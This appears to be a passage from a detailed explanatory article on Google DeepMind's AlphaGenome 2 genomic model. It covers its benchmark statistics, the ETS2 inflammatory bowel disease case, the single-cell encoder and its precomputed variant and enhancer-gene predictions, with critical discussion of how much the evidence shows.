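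Geneticists can combine the model's result with evidence from fine-mapping instead of relying on a threshold alone. If the test had one control per causal variant, a causal variant is nine times as likely to pass the threshold as a harmless one (30% against 3.3%), so passing multiplies a variant's weight by nine. Failing multiplies it by 0.72 (70% divided by 96.7%).

In the earlier example, variants A, B and C had Bayes factors of 60, 30 and 10 and equal starting odds. If only B passes the threshold, the weights become 43, 270 and 7, and B's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.84. If none of the three passes, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Passing can therefore be informative even when the threshold's precision is modest. But the model misses 70% of causal variants, so failing the threshold is a poor reason to rule a variant out.

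### Specialized single-cell models

Gayoso and colleagues also compared AlphaGenome 2 with specialized models trained on single-cell data from the test cohorts. Although the specialized models had the advantage of training on these cells, AlphaGenome 2 did better even when it received them only through the cell encoder, without fine-tuning.

The model scooby is an example of this approach. Hingerl, Martens and colleagues built it from Borzoi, which had already learned to predict bulk measurements. They added a small set of trainable weights to adapt Borzoi's description of DNA to single-cell data. They also added a decoder that combines this description with an embedding of an individual cell to predict the cell's gene expression and chromatin accessibility. Training on 63,683 bone marrow cells took two days on eight graphics processors.

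For genes in parts of the genome held out of training, scooby's predictions of expression within a cell type had an average correlation of 0.86 with the measurements. But much of this correlation comes from predicting which genes are active in most cells. When the researchers removed each gene's average and each cell type's average, leaving only the differences between cell types, the correlation fell to 0.54. An earlier single-cell model, seq2cells, did worse than scooby on both kinds of prediction when the two were compared on genes that neither was trained on. Its correlation for differences between cell types was 0.43, compared with 0.55 for scooby.

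Scooby can also make predictions for cells absent from its training data. Hingerl and colleagues retrained the model without any normoblasts, which are nearly mature red blood cells, and its correlation for these cells fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. But normoblasts develop from cells that remained in the training data, and the researchers do not expect scooby to work for drastically different cell types.

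In scooby, information about the cell enters only in the decoder, which resembles the late conditioning that DeepMind found to be of little use. Adapting Borzoi's description of DNA to single-cell data did help, since the correlation for differences between cell types dropped from 0.54 to 0.50 without this step. AlphaGenome 2 was trained on a much wider range of cells than scooby, so early conditioning may not be the only reason for its better results.

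Other researchers are trying different designs. *MUSS* (2026) presents a model that builds shared representations of genes and open stretches of DNA and combines them differently depending on the cell. It also points to a limit that remains in AlphaGenome 2, since even a window of a million letters leaves out most of the genome and much of the network through which genes regulate one another.

### Finding the variant and finding the cell

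A model can have high recall without identifying the right cell type. Suppose a variant raises a gene's expression only in monocytes, and a model predicts the same increase in all 28 cell types. If the test compares the variant with controls in monocytes, the model counts as having found it. Its 27 wrong predictions lower its score only if the test also includes the variant in the other cell types. A model with little ability to distinguish cell types could therefore find many causal variants, especially those that act in several types.

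Differences in a mutation's effect between cell types are harder to predict than its average effect. *BEND 2.0* (2026), a set of benchmarks for DNA models, includes a test of AlphaGenome on mutations in 128 regulatory elements. Researchers had measured each mutation's effect in HepG2, a line of liver cancer cells, and in K562, a line of leukemia cells. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated at 0.532 with the average effect in the two lines, but at only 0.398 with the difference between them. Liver and leukemia cells differ much more than two kinds of T cell do, so the problem may be worse among closely related immune cells. AlphaGenome 2's early conditioning is meant to reduce this problem.

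The TenK10K data could support a more direct test. Researchers could take variants with a clear effect in one cell type and check how often the model ranks that type first of the 28. Random guessing would be right about 3.6% of the time. They would have to limit the comparison to cell types with enough cells, because low statistical power can make a real effect look absent.

Chromatin data would provide a second check. A TenK10K abstract in *Lightning Talk GENEMAPPERS 2026* (2026) describes measurements of chromatin accessibility in 3.5 million blood cells from 1,042 donors. The researchers found 243,273 associations between a variant and the accessibility of a stretch of DNA, 60% of them specific to one cell type. If AlphaGenome 2 predicts that a variant raises a gene's expression in monocytes by opening an enhancer, these data could show whether the enhancer is more open in the monocytes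 of people with the variant, and whether it is also more open in their T cells.

### What blood can show about brain, gut and pancreas

Some of the model's ability may well carry over to other organs, because AlphaGenome 2 uses one network for all conditions and many transcription factors work in more than one tissue. If the network has learned how a single-letter change weakens a transcription factor's binding site in blood cells, it can apply this wherever the same factor is present. Its training data also cover more than 100 million cells from 68 tissues, according to Newzroom dot Africa.

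The benchmark does not measure how well this works, though, and immune cells are probably a favorable case. Researchers have profiled blood cells in many people and conditions but have far less data on the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas. Neurons and beta cells also depend on transcription factors that blood cells hardly use, so a benchmark on immune cells provides little evidence of whether the model has learned those factors' binding sites.

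The result is most relevant to immune cells in other organs. Many gut macrophages develop from monocytes that leave the blood, so success in monocytes gives some reason to trust the model in gut macrophages. It gives less reason to trust the model in the cells that line the gut, although they occur in the same tissue as the macrophages. But macrophages also change their gene expression when they settle in the gut, and a blood sample cannot capture that change.

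DeepMind could find the score threshold for 90% precision because the benchmark included the correct answers. A researcher who scores variants in neurons has no such answers and cannot assume that the threshold from T cells applies. Even a researcher who knows how a score ranks among those of common variants would not know how large it must be in neurons for 90% of the selected variants to be correct.

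Rare variants present a similar problem, even in blood. TenK10K found rare-variant effects for 47% of genes, but only by combining many rare variants near the same gene, so we know that at least some of them matter but not which ones. Common-variant eQTLs provide much better evidence about the effects of changing individual DNA letters, but one of the main reasons to use a model like AlphaGenome 2 is that it can score variants too rare for an eQTL study.

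Similar tests are already possible in other organs. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* describes a study by Fujita and colleagues that found eQTLs for about 10,000 genes in cell types of the brain's outer layer. Alegbe and colleagues mapped eQTLs in 86 cell types from gut and blood. Researchers could use both datasets to measure precision and recall in cells more relevant to the diseases being studied, though smaller cohorts yield fewer variants that fine-mapping can identify with confidence. Few living people can donate beta cells, so editing variants in cells grown from stem cells may be more practical.

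## A case with a known answer: ETS2 in inflammatory bowel disease

The correct answers in the TenK10K benchmark come from statistics, but at one locus on chromosome 21, laboratory experiments had traced a disease risk to a variant, a gene and a type of cell before AlphaGenome 2 existed. DeepMind tested the model on this locus, and its predictions gave the same explanation as the experiments. *A disease-associated gene desert directs macrophage inflammation through ETS2* (Stankey, Bourges and colleagues, 2024) reports the experimental work, led by James Lee of the Francis Crick Institute in London.

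### From a gene desert to a gene

The locus is a gene desert, a region with no protein-coding genes. Its more common form raises the risk of five inflammatory diseases. Two of them, Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, make up inflammatory bowel disease (IBD). The others are ankylosing spondylitis, which mainly affects the spine; primary sclerosing cholangitis, which affects the bile ducts; and Takayasu's arteritis, which affects large arteries. Geneticists first linked the region to disease more than a decade ago, according to *The role of ETS2 in macrophage inflammation*, a later article by the same group.

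Colocalization tests indicated that the five diseases share a causal variant at this locus. Since all five involve the immune system, the researchers looked for an enhancer active in immune cells. They searched existing maps of a chemical mark on histones that accompanies active enhancers, and found an enhancer specific to monocytes and macrophages. Macrophages engulf microbes and release proteins that drive inflammation.

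Earlier studies had proposed several nearby genes, including *PSMG1*, *BRWD1* and *ETS2*. Existing data from monocytes supported *ETS2*, although it was the farthest from the locus, about 290,000 letters away. The locus physically touches the start of *ETS2*, and people with the riskier form of the locus tend to have higher *ETS2* expression. But neither finding proves that the locus regulates the gene.

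The researchers therefore cut 1,850 letters, including the enhancer, out of the DNA of human monocytes. They then grew the monocytes into macrophages in a mixture of inflammatory substances. They had chosen this mixture from 67 ways of activating these cells because it best reproduced the gene expression of monocytes and macrophages from patients with active IBD. In unedited cells, the mixture raised the expression of all three genes. In edited cells, *ETS2* expression rose far less, while *PSMG1* and *BRWD1* expression rose as it did in unedited cells. This is strong evidence that the enhancer regulates *ETS2*, but not the other two genes, in macrophages.

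### From seven variants to one

Fine-mapping left seven variants in the 99% credible set. They lie within about 2,000 letters of one another, and people inherit them together so often that the IBD data could not separate them.

Stankey and colleagues used a massively parallel reporter assay, which they first had to adapt to macrophages grown from donated blood. They made overlapping pieces of DNA, each with 114 letters from the locus, and tested them in cells from eight donors. Only one stretch, 442 letters long, acted as an enhancer, and it contained three of the seven variants. Two of the three had no effect on the reporter gene, but the third, rs2836882, had the largest effect of all the candidates. People have either G or A at this position, and G, the letter linked to higher disease risk, increased the reporter's activity, which agrees with the eQTL.

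The researchers also examined the variant in its natural place in the genome. In macrophages from people with one copy of each letter, a transcription factor called PU.1 bound more than four times as strongly to the DNA with G as to the DNA with A. PU.1 can start to open DNA so that other transcription factors can bind. In monocytes from 16 people with one copy of each letter, the DNA with G was also more open. In a comparison of a few donors, enhancer activity across the locus was about 2.5 times as high in people with two copies of G as in people with two copies of A.

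The proposed mechanism is that more PU.1 binds to the G version, which opens the enhancer and raises *ETS2* expression. The evidence for the variant is weaker than the evidence for the gene. A chromosome with G usually also carries the riskier version of the other six variants, so comparing natural chromosomes cannot show which one is responsible. The reporter assay can test each variant separately, but only in short pieces of DNA. The researchers did not change the single letter in the genome of a living cell, and they call rs2836882 the "putative" causal variant. It is very probably the causal one, but the case would be stronger if editing G to A in macrophages lowered *ETS2* expression.

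G, the riskier letter, is also the more common one. It appears in about 75% of the copies of this position in Europeans and more than 90% in Africans. If the letters combine at random, 56% of Europeans have two copies of G, 38% have one and 6% have none. Most people with G never develop any of the five diseases. Stankey and colleagues suggest that G may have remained common because a stronger macrophage response helps against bacteria.

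### What ETS2 does, and how a drug might block it

*ETS2* encodes a transcription factor. When the researchers disabled the gene in macrophages, the cells released less of several inflammatory proteins, engulfed fewer particles and produced fewer of the reactive molecules that damage tissue. Adding *ETS2* RNA to resting macrophages had the opposite effect, which grew with the dose. It also made the cells resemble macrophages from the gut of people with Crohn's disease.

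The gene's importance extends beyond this locus, since more than 20 genes linked to IBD risk became less active when the researchers disabled *ETS2*. The 241 IBD loci they tested also overlapped more with the genes that *ETS2* regulates than any of five million random sets of matched variants did.

No drug blocks ETS2 specifically, so the researchers searched a database of about 6,000 small molecules for those whose effects on gene expression are similar to the effects of disabling *ETS2*. The largest group of matches were MEK inhibitors, which doctors already use for other conditions, including neurofibromatosis, a genetic disease that causes tumors on nerves. MEK is an enzyme that helps activate ETS-family transcription factors. In cultured gut biopsies from people with active, untreated IBD, a MEK inhibitor reduced the release of inflammatory proteins about as much as infliximab, a standard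 IBD drug.

Turning this result in cultured tissue into a treatment would take much more work. MEK also functions in many other tissues, and its inhibitors have multiple side effects, so Stankey and colleagues doubt that patients could take them for years. They suggest attaching the drugs to antibodies that deliver them to macrophages. Alsoud, who reviewed the study for the European Crohn's and Colitis Organisation, also considers targeted delivery an important next step.

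### What DeepMind asked the model

文婷 reports that DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 seven candidate variants (presumably the same seven), and that the model picked out the one that the experiments had identified, along with the gene and the type of immune cell. According to Лищук, the model predicted that a distant regulatory sequence excessively activates *ETS2* in gut macrophages. The prediction therefore matched the experiments on the variant, the gene, the direction of the effect and the cells.

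The reference genome usually has the more common letter, which here is G. A correct score for *ETS2* would then be negative, because changing G to A lowers the gene's expression.

The press accounts give the direction of the predicted effect but not its size. Comparing the predicted and measured sizes would be a harder test, and they may well differ even if the model is right about the variant. Stankey and colleagues found that the ETS2 protein binds to the enhancer of its own gene, and that changing the amount of ETS2 changed the enhancer's activity in a way that suggests positive feedback. A small initial increase in *ETS2* could therefore grow. AlphaGenome 2 does not simulate such feedback, so it may underestimate the final effect.

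This locus was difficult in some respects. The model had to link a one-letter change to a gene 290,000 letters away. Choosing the nearest gene, a common rule of thumb, would have given the wrong gene. A search for PU.1's usual binding pattern would probably have missed the variant, because rs2836882 does not lie within one.

In other respects this case was easier than most. Researchers have studied monocytes and macrophages extensively, and the locus has a matching eQTL in them, which most loci for immune diseases lack. Existing data had pointed Lee's group to the cell type and the gene before they edited any DNA. Choosing among the seven variants from existing data was the hardest part. A random guess had a 14% chance of being right, and an informed guess would have had better odds because published measurements showed PU.1 binding at rs2836882 in macrophages.

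### What half an hour of computing can replace

According to 文婷, Lee told *Nature* that the model produced in 30 minutes an answer that had taken his group a year and a half of experiments. The comparison is fair for DeepMind's question of which of seven variants acts, on which gene and in which cells.

The analysis required a list of seven candidate variants from a GWAS and fine-mapping, both of which depend on DNA from many patients. Its half hour of work produced a prediction about *ETS2* RNA, but did not show what the gene does in macrophages, whether a drug can counteract it or how inflamed gut tissue responds to that drug. Most of the 2024 paper addresses these questions, which matter most for treatment.

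If Lee's group had started with the prediction, they might have edited the enhancer without first adapting the reporter assay to macrophages. They would still have needed the edit, because a prediction that is probably right is a good reason to do an experiment but a poor basis for a drug program that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The gain in speed matters more across many loci than at any single one. When Stankey and colleagues wrote their paper, geneticists knew of more than 240 loci for IBD and had worked out the mechanism at fewer than ten. At half an hour each, AlphaGenome 2 could analyze 240 loci in five days. Laboratories could not test the predictions nearly as quickly, so they would have to choose which to pursue, and for that they need to know how often the model is wrong.

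### How much one success can show

Gayoso and colleagues write that AlphaGenome 2 "can pinpoint causal variants at complex trait loci." The *ETS2* case supports this claim, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. With one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Even this interval assumes that someone picked the locus at random. DeepMind chose it, and the answer had been public for more than two years. Suppose that a model is right at 30% of loci and its developers try ten before choosing one to present. The chance that they have at least one success to show is

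1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

For a worse model, right at 16% of loci, the chance of at least one success in ten loci is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 83%. A published success would therefore barely help a reader tell the two models apart. If the developers had committed to a single locus beforehand, the better model would have been almost twice as likely to succeed as the worse one. The strength of the *ETS2* result as evidence depends partly on how many other loci DeepMind tried.

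Knowing the answer can also subtly influence which cell types people include in a test, which kind of score they use and how they combine scores for expression and chromatin. Several options may be reasonable, and people tend to stop looking for problems once the expected result appears.

AlphaGenome 2 is much less likely than a chatbot to have memorized the answer, because its training data contain no disease associations or scientific articles. A chatbot's training data could include the 2024 paper.

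Parts of the answer may still have been in the training data. If the training data included this part of chromosome 21, the model had already learned that the enhancer is active in macrophages and that macrophages express *ETS2*, so naming macrophages would be partly recall. The model could not have recalled the effect of replacing G with A in the same way, because the reference genome has only one of the two letters. The choice of variant is therefore the most impressive part of the result, although its experimental answer is also the least certain.

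### A test that would count for more

More known cases would help, but fewer than ten IBD loci had been resolved by 2024. A test on those loci would be small, and the developers could already know every answer. A better test would start with loci that nobody has explained.

An independent group could select 50 such loci by a fixed rule and give the model the credible set for each. Before any experiment, the group would publish the predicted variant, gene, direction of effect and cell type for each locus, along with the exact model version and scoring method. The model should be allowed to give no answer when all the predicted effects are negligible. A laboratory that had not seen the predictions would then edit the variants in the relevant cells and measure the expression of nearby genes.

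If the model got 15 of the 50 loci right, its estimated success rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. That interval is still wide, but far more useful than one from a single case. The group should run simpler methods on the same loci, such as choosing the nearest gene or the variant in the most accessible DNA. If one of these did equally well, the neural network would have added little.

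Editing every candidate would be expensive. With seven variants per locus, 50 loci would require 350 edits, and more if the laboratory tested several cell types. A cheaper version would edit only the model's first choice and one other candidate, picked at random, at each locus, for a total of 100 edits. It would show how often the first choice has the predicted effect and how much more often it has an effect than the random candidate. It would not identify the correct variant if neither variant had an effect.

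Existing data allow a preliminary test without any editing. Alegbe and colleagues matched eQTLs from gut and blood cells to 180 of 321 IBD loci, which gives a candidate gene and cell type for each. Their cell-type eQTLs were less likely than those from whole tissue to act on the nearest gene, so a model could not do well on them using distance alone. Someone who had not seen the matches could set the scoring rules in advance, run AlphaGenome 2 on the 180 loci and compare its predictions with the matches, although some of the matches will be wrong.

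The editing experiments would be more useful at the other 141 loci. These loci have no match in the eQTL data, so a correct prediction there would explain a disease association that the largest single-cell study of the gut left unexplained.

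## Cell states the model had not seen: T cells after COVID-19 vaccination

Some of the 141 unexplained loci may have no match because the variant acts only in a state that the gut study rarely captured, such as the early hours of an infection. AlphaGenome 2's catalog of reference conditions has a similar gap, since it covers only cells that researchers have already profiled and labeled. DeepMind therefore added a way for researchers to describe a new state with their own single-cell data, and demonstrated it on T cells from a study of a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine.

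### Why a fixed list of cell types is not enough

A resting T cell can circulate for years while doing very little. When its receptor recognizes a fragment of a virus, the cell begins to divide and changes the activity of thousands of genes. Transcription factors such as NF-κB, which a resting cell keeps mostly outside the nucleus, away from the DNA, cause part of this change. A variant that weakens an NF-κB binding site has no visible effect in a resting cell, because almost no NF-κB binds there, but it may lower the expression of a nearby gene once the cell is activated. Newzroom dot Africa reports that DeepMind gives infection and vaccination as examples of when such effects can appear.

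It is unclear how many disease loci depend on these states. Alegbe and colleagues matched only two of their 180 loci solely through effects that depend on inflammation or another trait of the donor. The true number may well be higher, because showing that an effect differs between two states takes more data than showing that it exists. Suppose a variant raises the logarithm of a gene's expression by 0.20 in activated cells and by 0.10 in resting cells, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. The effects are 5 and 2.5 standard errors from zero, so both are detectable. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of

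√(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057

The difference is then only 1.8 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96, even though the variant's true effect is twice as strong in activated cells.

Some states are also hard to sample at all. Nobody takes a biopsy from a healthy gut on the day before Crohn's disease begins.

### How the cell encoder turns cells into a condition

To get a prediction for a new cell state, a researcher supplies single-cell RNA sequencing data from up to 256 human cells. The cell encoder converts these data into a condition, which the sequence model uses in the same way as a reference condition.

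The encoder comes from an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. One half compresses a cell's gene expression into a short list of numbers, and the other uses that list to approximate the original expression. The network is trained to make this approximation accurate, so the list has to preserve what distinguishes one cell from another. Compression is possible because the expression of many genes varies together. If activation raises hundreds of genes at once, a few numbers may be enough to record how activated a T cell is. Training needs no labels, so it can include cells that nobody has classified as resting or activated. According to Gayoso and colleagues, DeepMind drew the training cells from 107 million human profiles, which came from the public repository CELLxGENE and the single-cell data DeepMind had already collected for pre-training.

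The sequence model cannot use the autoencoder's numbers directly, because it learned its own 256 numbers for each reference condition. *AlphaGenome 2 출시* explains that a small two-layer network, called an adapter, translates between them. DeepMind trained the adapter in the fourth stage, post-training, while keeping the sequence model frozen. The training presumably favored translations that let the model accurately predict the cells' measured gene expression.

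Using many cells reduces noise. Suppose sequencing detects an average of 0.1 RNA molecules from a gene per cell. It then detects none in about 90% of cells, so a zero in one cell is weak evidence that the gene is inactive. In 20 cells it detects about two molecules, with a 14% chance of detecting none. In 256 cells it detects about 26, with a random error of roughly 20%. The cells should share a state, however, because mixing resting and activated cells averages the two states, as in a pseudobulk.

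In its documentation, Google DeepMind advises researchers to start with a reference condition, which covers most uses. It presents the encoder as a way to apply the model to their own data without fine-tuning. This can save considerable time, since training a specialized model such as scooby can take days. Freezing the sequence model also prevents a small or noisy dataset from overwriting what the model has learned about DNA.

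But a frozen model cannot learn anything new about DNA. If a transcription factor is active only in the new state, training gave the network no signal from which to learn its binding sites. The condition can only strengthen or weaken signals that the network already detects. The encoder should therefore work best when a new state combines regulatory features that occur elsewhere in the training data. T cell activation is probably such a case, because NF-κB is also active in many other kinds of stimulated cells.

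The best evidence for the encoder is AlphaGenome 2's success against the specialized single-cell models, which used measured eQTLs. This shows that the encoder can handle new datasets, but common blood cells from new donors are much easier to handle than a cell state that no training dataset contains.

### What the vaccine demonstration involved

Лищук describes the demonstration in the Russian science magazine N+1. DeepMind gave the model unfamiliar single-cell data from the vaccine study. The model distinguished activated T cells from resting ones and predicted that a variant linked to severe COVID-19 disturbs gene activity more in the activated cells. Лищук does not name the study, the variant or the gene, and mentions no comparison between the prediction and measured effects. The demonstration therefore shows how researchers might use the encoder, but provides little evidence that its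 predictions are right.

Distinguishing activated T cells from resting ones was the easier part. Activation changes the expression of so many genes that ordinary clustering software can usually separate the two states, and the encoder receives the expression of those genes as its input. Its success does show that compressing this input to a few hundred numbers did not erase the difference, which any prediction about activated cells depends on.

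Predicting the variant's effect was harder, because the model had to predict from the DNA sequence how a change would matter in each state. The interpretation of the result depends on the scale. If a gene has an expression of 10 in resting cells and 100 in activated cells, and a variant lowers both by 20%, expression falls by 2 units in resting cells and 20 in activated cells, so the variant seems ten times as strong after activation. On AlphaGenome 2's logarithmic scale, both scores are log₂(0.8) = −0.32, and the variant acts equally in both states. A larger effect in activated cells on the logarithmic scale would be better evidence that activation changes how the cell responds to the variant, provided the gene is also reasonably active in resting cells.

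Researchers could check such a prediction in people who carry one copy of each version of the variant. Both versions are in the same cells, so age, health and treatment affect them alike. If the gene's RNA also contains a letter that differs between the two copies, researchers can use sequencing to measure how much RNA comes from each. A split of 49 to 51 in resting cells and 35 to 65 in activated cells would support the prediction. Neighboring variants could still cause this imbalance, so researchers would also have to edit the variant in T cells and compare the edit's effects in resting and activated cells.

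The result would also not necessarily apply to severe COVID-19. T cells that respond to a vaccine encounter one viral protein in a person without the infection, while T cells in severe disease may spend days in damaged, inflamed lungs. Comparing two states of T cells cannot show that the variant matters most in T cells, because it might have a larger effect in macrophages or in the cells that line the lungs.

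Лищук also writes that the model can forecast a cell's other states from its gene activity in one state. But in the design that Gayoso and colleagues describe, the cell's state is an input. A researcher who has only resting T cells would need data from activated ones, or a suitable reference condition, to predict what a variant does after activation.

### Filling in measurements that nobody has made

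If a researcher has measured only RNA, AlphaGenome 2 can predict which enhancers are open in the same cells, even for a condition that comes from the cell encoder.

As a simplified example, suppose the training data include both gene expression and chromatin accessibility for resting and activated macrophages, but only gene expression for activated T cells. The model can learn from the macrophages that DNA with NF-κB binding sites tends to open when certain genes become active. The condition derived from the activated T cells' expression data resembles that of activated macrophages in this respect and those of other T cells in most others. The model can then predict that NF-κB sites also open in activated T cells, especially where the surrounding sequence resembles DNA that is open in other T cells.

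Predicting accessibility from expression works to the extent that both depend on the same transcription factors. But a cell can open an enhancer while the gene it controls is still silent. Several enhancers can also raise the expression of the same gene, and the amount of RNA does not show which of them is responsible. In such cases the model has to rely on the DNA sequence and on similar cells, so its prediction may be wrong where the new state is unusual.

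Google DeepMind attaches one of three labels to every predicted track:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `observed` | The training data include this measurement in this condition. |
| `imputed_supported` | The training data lack this measurement, but the model can infer it from another measurement made in the same condition. |
| `imputed_exploratory` | DeepMind has not benchmarked this kind of prediction, and users should treat it as a hypothesis. |

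Even a track labeled `observed` is a prediction, and the label does not mean that anyone has measured a variant's effect in those cells. A track labeled `imputed_supported` may still be wrong at a particular enhancer, because a model can predict most open DNA correctly and miss the few places that distinguish one cell state from another.

Imputation helps researchers decide what to measure next. If the model predicts that a variant closes an enhancer in activated T cells, a laboratory can measure accessibility in those cells instead of starting with a broad survey. However, the imputed accessibility is not independent evidence for the predicted change in expression, because in this case both predictions come from the same model and rely on the same RNA data to represent the cell state.

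### When the new cells differ too much from the training data

The encoder works for many cell types, but Google DeepMind warns that the model may fail to capture the variation in a user's data if they differ substantially from the training data. Such a failure may be hard to notice because the encoder always produces a condition. For a very unusual T cell, it may produce one close to that of an ordinary T cell, and the software would then return plausible predictions for the wrong state.

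The difference can also be technical. Freezing cells, using a different sequencing method or separating cells from solid tissue can change which RNA molecules researchers detect, and the separation can switch on stress genes. An encoder that has not learned to ignore these changes may treat them as part of the cell's state.

Newzroom dot Africa points out that DeepMind's announcement and documentation do not specify how many of the single-cell profiles come from people of African ancestry. This makes it hard to judge how well the encoder represents their cells.

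Users can check the model by comparing its predictions of a gene's expression in resting and activated cells with measurements they already have. If the measured expression rises from 10 to 40 but the predicted expression rises only from 12 to 13, the model has not captured how activation affects that gene, and there is little reason to trust its predictions about nearby variants. Good agreement is weaker evidence, because the encoder used the same measurements to create the condition. It also doesn't show that the model has found the right enhancer.

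### A cell's state may be a result of the disease

Suppose the encoder receives macrophages from the inflamed gut of people with Crohn's disease, and the model predicts that a risk variant acts much more strongly in them than in macrophages from healthy people. The variant may help sustain the inflammation, or it may have caused the disease years earlier through a small effect in healthy macrophages, which inflammation then made larger. The prediction would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show that the inflamed state causes the disease.

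Treatment can be similarly misleading. Doctors often give steroids to people with severe COVID-19, and steroids change gene expression in immune cells. If researchers compare these patients' T cells with those of untreated people who had mild infections, a difference in a variant's predicted effect may come from the steroids.

A cell's expression also depends on the donor's own variants. If all 256 cells come from one person, the condition partly reflects that person's genome, possibly including the variant under study. In that case, the model compares two versions of the DNA sequence, but the condition still partly reflects the donor's version. This probably matters little for a variant that affects one gene among thousands, but it could matter more for one that changes a transcription factor and, through it, hundreds of other genes. Using cells from several donors reduces the influence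 of any one genome.

The model also holds the cell state fixed when it compares the two versions of a variant, so it misses effects that work by changing the state. Suppose a gene's expression is 10 in resting T cells and 100 in activated ones, and a variant elsewhere in the genome raises the share of activated cells from 10% to 15%. The gene's average expression rises by 24%, from 19 to 23.5, although its expression within each state stays the same. AlphaGenome 2 would correctly predict no effect in either state, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the variant does not affect the gene's average expression.

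Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by creating conditions from the cells of treated patients, untreated patients and healthy donors, after activating the donors' cells in the laboratory. If the predicted effect is equally large in activated cells from healthy donors, neither the disease nor its treatment is needed to explain it. Researchers could separately study whether activation contributes to the disease, using samples taken before people fall ill or trials of drugs that prevent activation.

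## Genome-wide predictions for trait-associated variants

DeepMind has used AlphaGenome 2 to score nearly 7 million variants across hundreds of human cell types, and to map which enhancers regulate which genes in those cells. Researchers who study a known disease locus may therefore not need to run the model themselves.

### What DeepMind computed in advance

The 7 million variants include those that GWAS have linked to a trait and others that are common in the population, according to Gayoso and colleagues. The set averages about one variant per 430 letters of the genome. GWAS mostly test common variants, so it should include most of the candidates at a typical locus.

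DeepMind intends the scores to help researchers answer what a GWAS leaves open: which variant has the effect, which gene it affects, in which direction and in which cells. The enhancer map can also help with variants that are not on the list. If a rare variant lies in an enhancer that the map links to a gene in liver cells, that gene is a good one to check first.

Лищук writes that DeepMind provides these results to researchers ready-made. For other variants, researchers can request predictions through the AlphaGenome API, which is free for non-commercial research. They cannot run the model on their own computers because DeepMind has not released its weights. Newzroom dot Africa reports that the API's terms forbid using the outputs to make clinical decisions or train other machine learning models.

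The list may serve some populations better than others. Newzroom dot Africa cites a review that found that more than 90% of the GWAS published by 2023 studied people of European descent. A European GWAS cannot detect a variant that has a frequency of 8% in West Africa but is almost absent in Europe, so such a variant would be on the list only if DeepMind also counted variants that are common in African populations.

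### How a sequence model links an enhancer to a gene

A sequence model can estimate an enhancer's influence on a gene by predicting the gene's expression twice, once with the normal sequence and once with the enhancer's letters scrambled:

link strength = log₂(expression with the enhancer intact / expression with the enhancer scrambled)

Suppose a gene has a predicted expression of 20 in both macrophages and T cells. Scrambling the enhancer lowers this to 10 in macrophages and 19 in T cells. The link strength is 1 in macrophages and 0.07 in T cells, so a map would link the enhancer to the gene only in macrophages.

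This takes a separate prediction for every enhancer. A faster method uses the gradient, which measures how much the predicted expression would respond to a small change at each position. One calculation covers the whole million-letter window, and enhancers that influence the gene should stand out as clusters of sensitive positions. But the gradient describes only small changes, so it may miss an enhancer whose complete loss would matter. For example, if an enhancer has two binding sites and needs only one of them to work, changing one site has little effect.

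Simpler methods can also link enhancers to genes. The activity-by-contact method multiplies an enhancer's measured activity by how often it touches the start of the gene, then divides the product by the total for all enhancers near that gene. An enhancer with an activity of 10 and a contact frequency of 0.02 has a product of 0.2, and one with an activity of 4 and a contact frequency of 0.1 has a product of 0.4. If these are the only two, their shares are 33% and 67%. However, the method needs measurements from the cell type being studied, and it cannot predict the effect of a single-letter DNA change.

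### Testing the links by switching enhancers off

The usual experimental test of whether an enhancer regulates a gene is CRISPR interference. Researchers take a version of the protein Cas9 that can find a DNA sequence but cannot cut it, and attach a second protein that shuts down nearby DNA. A guide RNA directs the pair to the enhancer. If the enhancer does regulate the gene, the cell makes less RNA from that gene than cells whose guide RNA has no relevant target. Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues brought together many such experiments in *An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions*, and researchers now use them as a benchmark.

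Most enhancers near a gene do not regulate it, so the benchmark contains far more false pairs than true ones. This makes overall accuracy a poor measure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tested pairs are real. A method that selects 80 pairs, 40 of them real, classifies 950 correctly, but so does a method that selects none. Precision and recall distinguish the two, because the first method has a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, while the second has a recall of 0%.

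Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 links enhancers to genes better than any earlier method. For distant enhancers, it outperformed both the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 and specialized single-cell models. Accuracy at long distances matters for GWAS signals, which are often far from the genes they affect. However, these comparisons do not establish that most of the links in the map are correct.

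Some of the benchmark's labels are also uncertain. If an experiment can detect only a drop in expression of 15% or more, an enhancer responsible for 8% of a gene's expression will count as a false pair. An enhancer can also be mislabeled this way when a second enhancer compensates for its loss. A model that correctly identifies such enhancers would lose points.

These experiments also require large numbers of cells that grow well in the laboratory, so most results come from a few cell lines. DeepMind's map covers hundreds of cell types, including many in which nobody has tested enhancers this way. As with the *BIN1* deletion, even a correct link does not show what a single-letter variant in the enhancer does.

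### How well the model does on complex traits

A complex trait, such as height or diabetes risk, is one that many variants influence. The *ETS2* case alone cannot show how often the model finds the causal variant at a locus for such a trait.

Researchers could estimate this from loci where fine-mapping has given one variant a probability above 90% of being causal. They would use the model to pick one candidate from that variant and its neighbors, and count how often the pick matches the fine-mapping. With 20 candidates per locus, a random pick would match 5% of the time, though picking the candidate in the most accessible DNA would probably match much more often.

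Even a high rate of agreement might not apply where researchers most need the model, at loci where fine-mapping cannot separate the candidates.

DeepMind has also applied AlphaGenome 2 to type 2 diabetes, according to 文婷. The aim was to narrow down the candidate variants and identify the genes and cells involved, so that researchers could choose experiments and look for drug targets. 文婷 does not name a variant, gene or cell type, or mention an experiment that confirmed a prediction, so the account shows how DeepMind hopes researchers will use the model but not how accurate it is.

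Type 2 diabetes would be a demanding test because several organs contribute to it. Beta cells in the pancreas release insulin, and the liver, muscles and fat respond to it. A variant could raise the risk by reducing insulin release or weakening the response to insulin, and these two problems may require different drugs.

### From a GWAS locus to an experiment

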